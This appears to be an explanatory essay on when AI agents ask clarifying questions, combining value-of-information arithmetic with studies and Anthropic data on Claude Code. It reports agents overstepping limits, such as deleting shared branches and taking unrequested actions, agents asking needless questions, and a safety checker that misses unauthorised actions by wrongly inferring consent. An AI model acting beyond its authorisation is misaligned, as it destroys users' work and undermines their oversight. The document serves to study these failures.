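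The value of asking is 4p while archiving is the better guess and 110(1 − p) once deleting is. It peaks at about 3.9 when p is 96.5% and is only 2 at 50%, where the agent is most uncertain. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 90% would ask at 50% but act without asking at 95%, where the answer is worth nearly twice as much. If an interruption lowers the payoff by 3, the agent should ask only when p is between 75% and about 97%.

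Unlike the walker's worst-case planner, a worst-case planner here would also ask. It would give up as much as 4 in reward for a correct answer, because archiving guarantees it 6 and knowing what the person wants guarantees it 10.

The value of asking also depends on whether the person can repair a mistake. If the drive keeps deleted files for a month, a wrong deletion might leave the person with 5 instead of −100. Deleting immediately is then worth 9.75, and asking first adds at most 0.25.

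### Whether agents notice missing information

Like the CoinRun agent with its single goal, an agent that considers only one reading has nothing to ask about. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the company Scale AI tested how often language-model agents notice that an instruction is incomplete. They took tasks that agents could usually complete or mostly complete and removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions, such as which file to use or what counted as a "top" customer. They then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing information mattered. In some cases the agents always failed, in some the results varied, and in others the agents reliably inferred what was missing.

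This produced 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks. Pu and colleagues gave five leading models three attempts at each task, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user was another language model, which had the original instructions and answered only questions about the missing parts. The table shows results for three of the models on two of the benchmarks, one on using software tools and one on repairing code. A task counts as a success if at least one of the three attempts succeeds.

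| Model | Tool use: attempts with a question | Tool use: success without / with questions | Code repair: attempts with a question | Code repair: success without / with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% / 74% | 81% | 69% / 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% / 71% | 11% | 79% / 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% / 65% | 0% | 73% / 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked often in one setting and rarely in the other. It solved 96% of the code-repair tasks when given complete instructions, so asking could have helped, but it recovered none of the performance it lost when instructions were incomplete. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions. Both models improved by 32 percentage points on the tool-use tasks, but each of GPT-5.2's questions contributed less than half as much as each of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

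The agents responded to how busy the user was. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts on the tool-use tasks, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and the score rose by 16.7 points. It also asked less when the missing information was easy to infer.

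These tests probably understate the difficulty of an instruction like "clear out the old files". The final set of tasks came from removing information outright. Pu and colleagues found that replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for agents, which often made a confident but wrong assumption. The scores also measure only progress on the task, so an agent that wrongly deletes a drive can score the same as one that leaves it alone.

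The share of vague instructions an agent asks about is a poor measure alone, because an agent that asks about everything would score 100%. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore also measures how often an agent correctly decides whether to ask, on complete instructions as well as vague ones. Its own agent asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions and made the right decision in 83.95% of all cases. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how often they were right.

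### Computing what a question is worth

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent calculates whether a question is worth asking. The language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, predicts how the user would answer each candidate question, and estimates how each possible answer would change those probabilities. The agent then computes each question's value of information and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value and stops asking when no question has a positive net value.

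Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on flight recommendations, online shopping and a guessing game with yes-or-no questions. In the game, the agent had to identify either one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. They compared it with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when they felt unsure, or asked until their confidence reached a threshold. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they varied the cost of a question in the guessing game and tuned the alternatives over nine settings:

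| Cost per question | Best alternative after tuning | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

In the last row, never asking was the best alternative. An agent with accurate beliefs shouldn't expect to do worse than that under this rule, because it asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the question costs. The negative score therefore suggests that the agent overestimated what it would gain by asking. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where each correct guess was worth ten times as much.

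The method has no confidence threshold to tune, so the researchers describe it as free of parameters, but it still needs a value for each outcome and a penalty for asking a question. In the game, the researchers chose those numbers. A person who types "clear out the old files" doesn't add that a wrong deletion is worth −100, so the agent has to estimate that value too.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) also consider that the user may correct the agent after it acts. Their method, REVOIR, asks a question only if asking has a higher expected value than acting now, and the value of acting includes what the agent would learn from a correction. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, they compared REVOIR with a version that chose questions by information gain and another that asked until its uncertainty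 fell below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini and no correction possible, both alternatives gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

In a comparison using a small Llama model, when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on those corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any other method. This is what the delete-or-archive example predicts for a drive that keeps deleted files.

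In a second test, a simulated household robot cooked meals for users with unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that the benchmark's designers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched an agent that always asked, while asking about one eleventh as many questions.

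Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that giving a model more time to reason didn't help it judge when to ask. An ordinary agent built on GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers didn't improve consistently. They suggest the agent used the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of considering whether the question was clear.

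REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could miss questions that are worth asking only as a series, as the walker with an unreliable source would. Its users were simulated, and its worst task score was zero, so a bad mistake scored no lower than a failure to help. Neither study tested anything like a loss of 100 from an action worth 10.

### How often deployed agents pause

The most detailed figures on agents in everyday use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also paused to ask more often than users interrupted it.

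When the agent stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. Claude classified the sessions for Anthropic, which warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The agent asked more often on harder tasks, but the data don't show whether the answers changed what it did.

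Users also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code needs a person's approval for each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

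Stepping in works well when the person can still undo the agent's action. In a separate sample of about a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude rated only 0.8% as irreversible.

### An approval that carries little information

The value of a question depends on how carefully the person answers it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor test 1,053 paid participants by replacing one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

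An approval this unreliable may not be worth asking for. Suppose the agent, still 95% sure that the person meant deletion, shows a prompt to delete the files. Someone who meant deletion always approves, and someone who meant archiving approves 86.4% of the time. An approval then raises the probability that the person meant deletion to only 95.7%, below the 96.5% at which deleting becomes the better choice. The agent should archive the files whether the person approves or refuses, so the prompt has no value. Obeying the answer would give an expected value of 5.2, less than the 6.2 from archiving without asking.

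The participants weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. A direct question might also get more attention than a permission prompt, since nobody can answer "delete or archive?" by clicking "approve". Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this difference may be because plans are wrong more often, but the difference suggests that people scrutinise a choice they recognise as theirs.

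### What an approval settles

Even after a person gives careful approval, the agent must decide how much the approval covers. If the person agrees to let the agent delete last year's test logs, the agent may take this as approval to delete only those logs now, or as approval for a class of actions, such as deleting any test log more than a year old. It may also store a preference in memory, such as "this person wants old files deleted", and apply it in every later session.

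Suppose the stored preference makes the agent 99% sure that "clear out the old files" means deletion. Deleting is then worth 8.9 and archiving about 6.0. But the drive now holds signed contracts, and the person's old approval, which was about test logs, may not apply to them. If it doesn't, the chance that the person meant deletion might be only 50%, which makes deleting worth −45. The agent should archive the files or ask again if it sees more than about a 5% chance that the approval doesn't apply. If it treats a genuine approval about test logs as an answer about contracts, it stops being cautious too early.

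*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a software project). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

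Auto mode is designed to prevent this by having a second model check risky actions before they run. The checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might have approved a similar action earlier, or asked for a tidy-up in words that didn't cover overwriting shared work.

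Standing permissions can be much broader than the people who grant them intend. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program written in Python or another scripting language to run. Someone might add such a rule to avoid approving every test run, but it also allows a script that deletes the whole drive. Auto mode ignores rules this broad and keeps narrower ones.

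Once an agent has standing permission, it stops asking and so gets no new answers that could show the permission is out of date. The walker on the known path has the opposite problem, because its caution likewise prevents it from getting evidence that could let it stop being cautious. An agent could record the circumstances of each approval and ask again when they change, but it would need to know which changes matter, much as Plaut and colleagues' agent needs a reliable measure of distance.

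### Needless questions and unauthorised actions

Agents that don't ask sometimes do more than the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls this overeager behaviour and treats it as a failure of authorisation, because the agent may be capable of completing the task within its limits. This behaviour is difficult to test for because, if researchers list the limits in the instructions, the agent can follow the list without inferring what the user would allow.

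*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the authorised scope was stated and in 17.1% when that statement was removed. The survey also reports that agents designed to ask before continuing, such as OpenHands, took substantially fewer unrequested actions than more permissive ones. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks across a range of agents and models. Its scenarios were built to provoke such behaviour, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

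Asking too many questions also has drawbacks. Pu and colleagues judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions in software tasks can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because irrelevant or unusable answers offset whatever the agent learns. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test suggests that people may also be less attentive to an important prompt after dozens of trivial ones.

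Anthropic's checker shows how a designer can trade one kind of mistake for the other. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them.

| Checker | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 is unauthorised, the second stage prevents about 81 needless blocks per 1,000 actions and lets through about one more unauthorised action for every 780 needless blocks it prevents. That trade is worthwhile if the extra mistake overwrites a draft the user can restore, but not if it destroys a company's only copy of its customer records. Each needless block does little harm, because a blocked agent usually just tries another approach. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.
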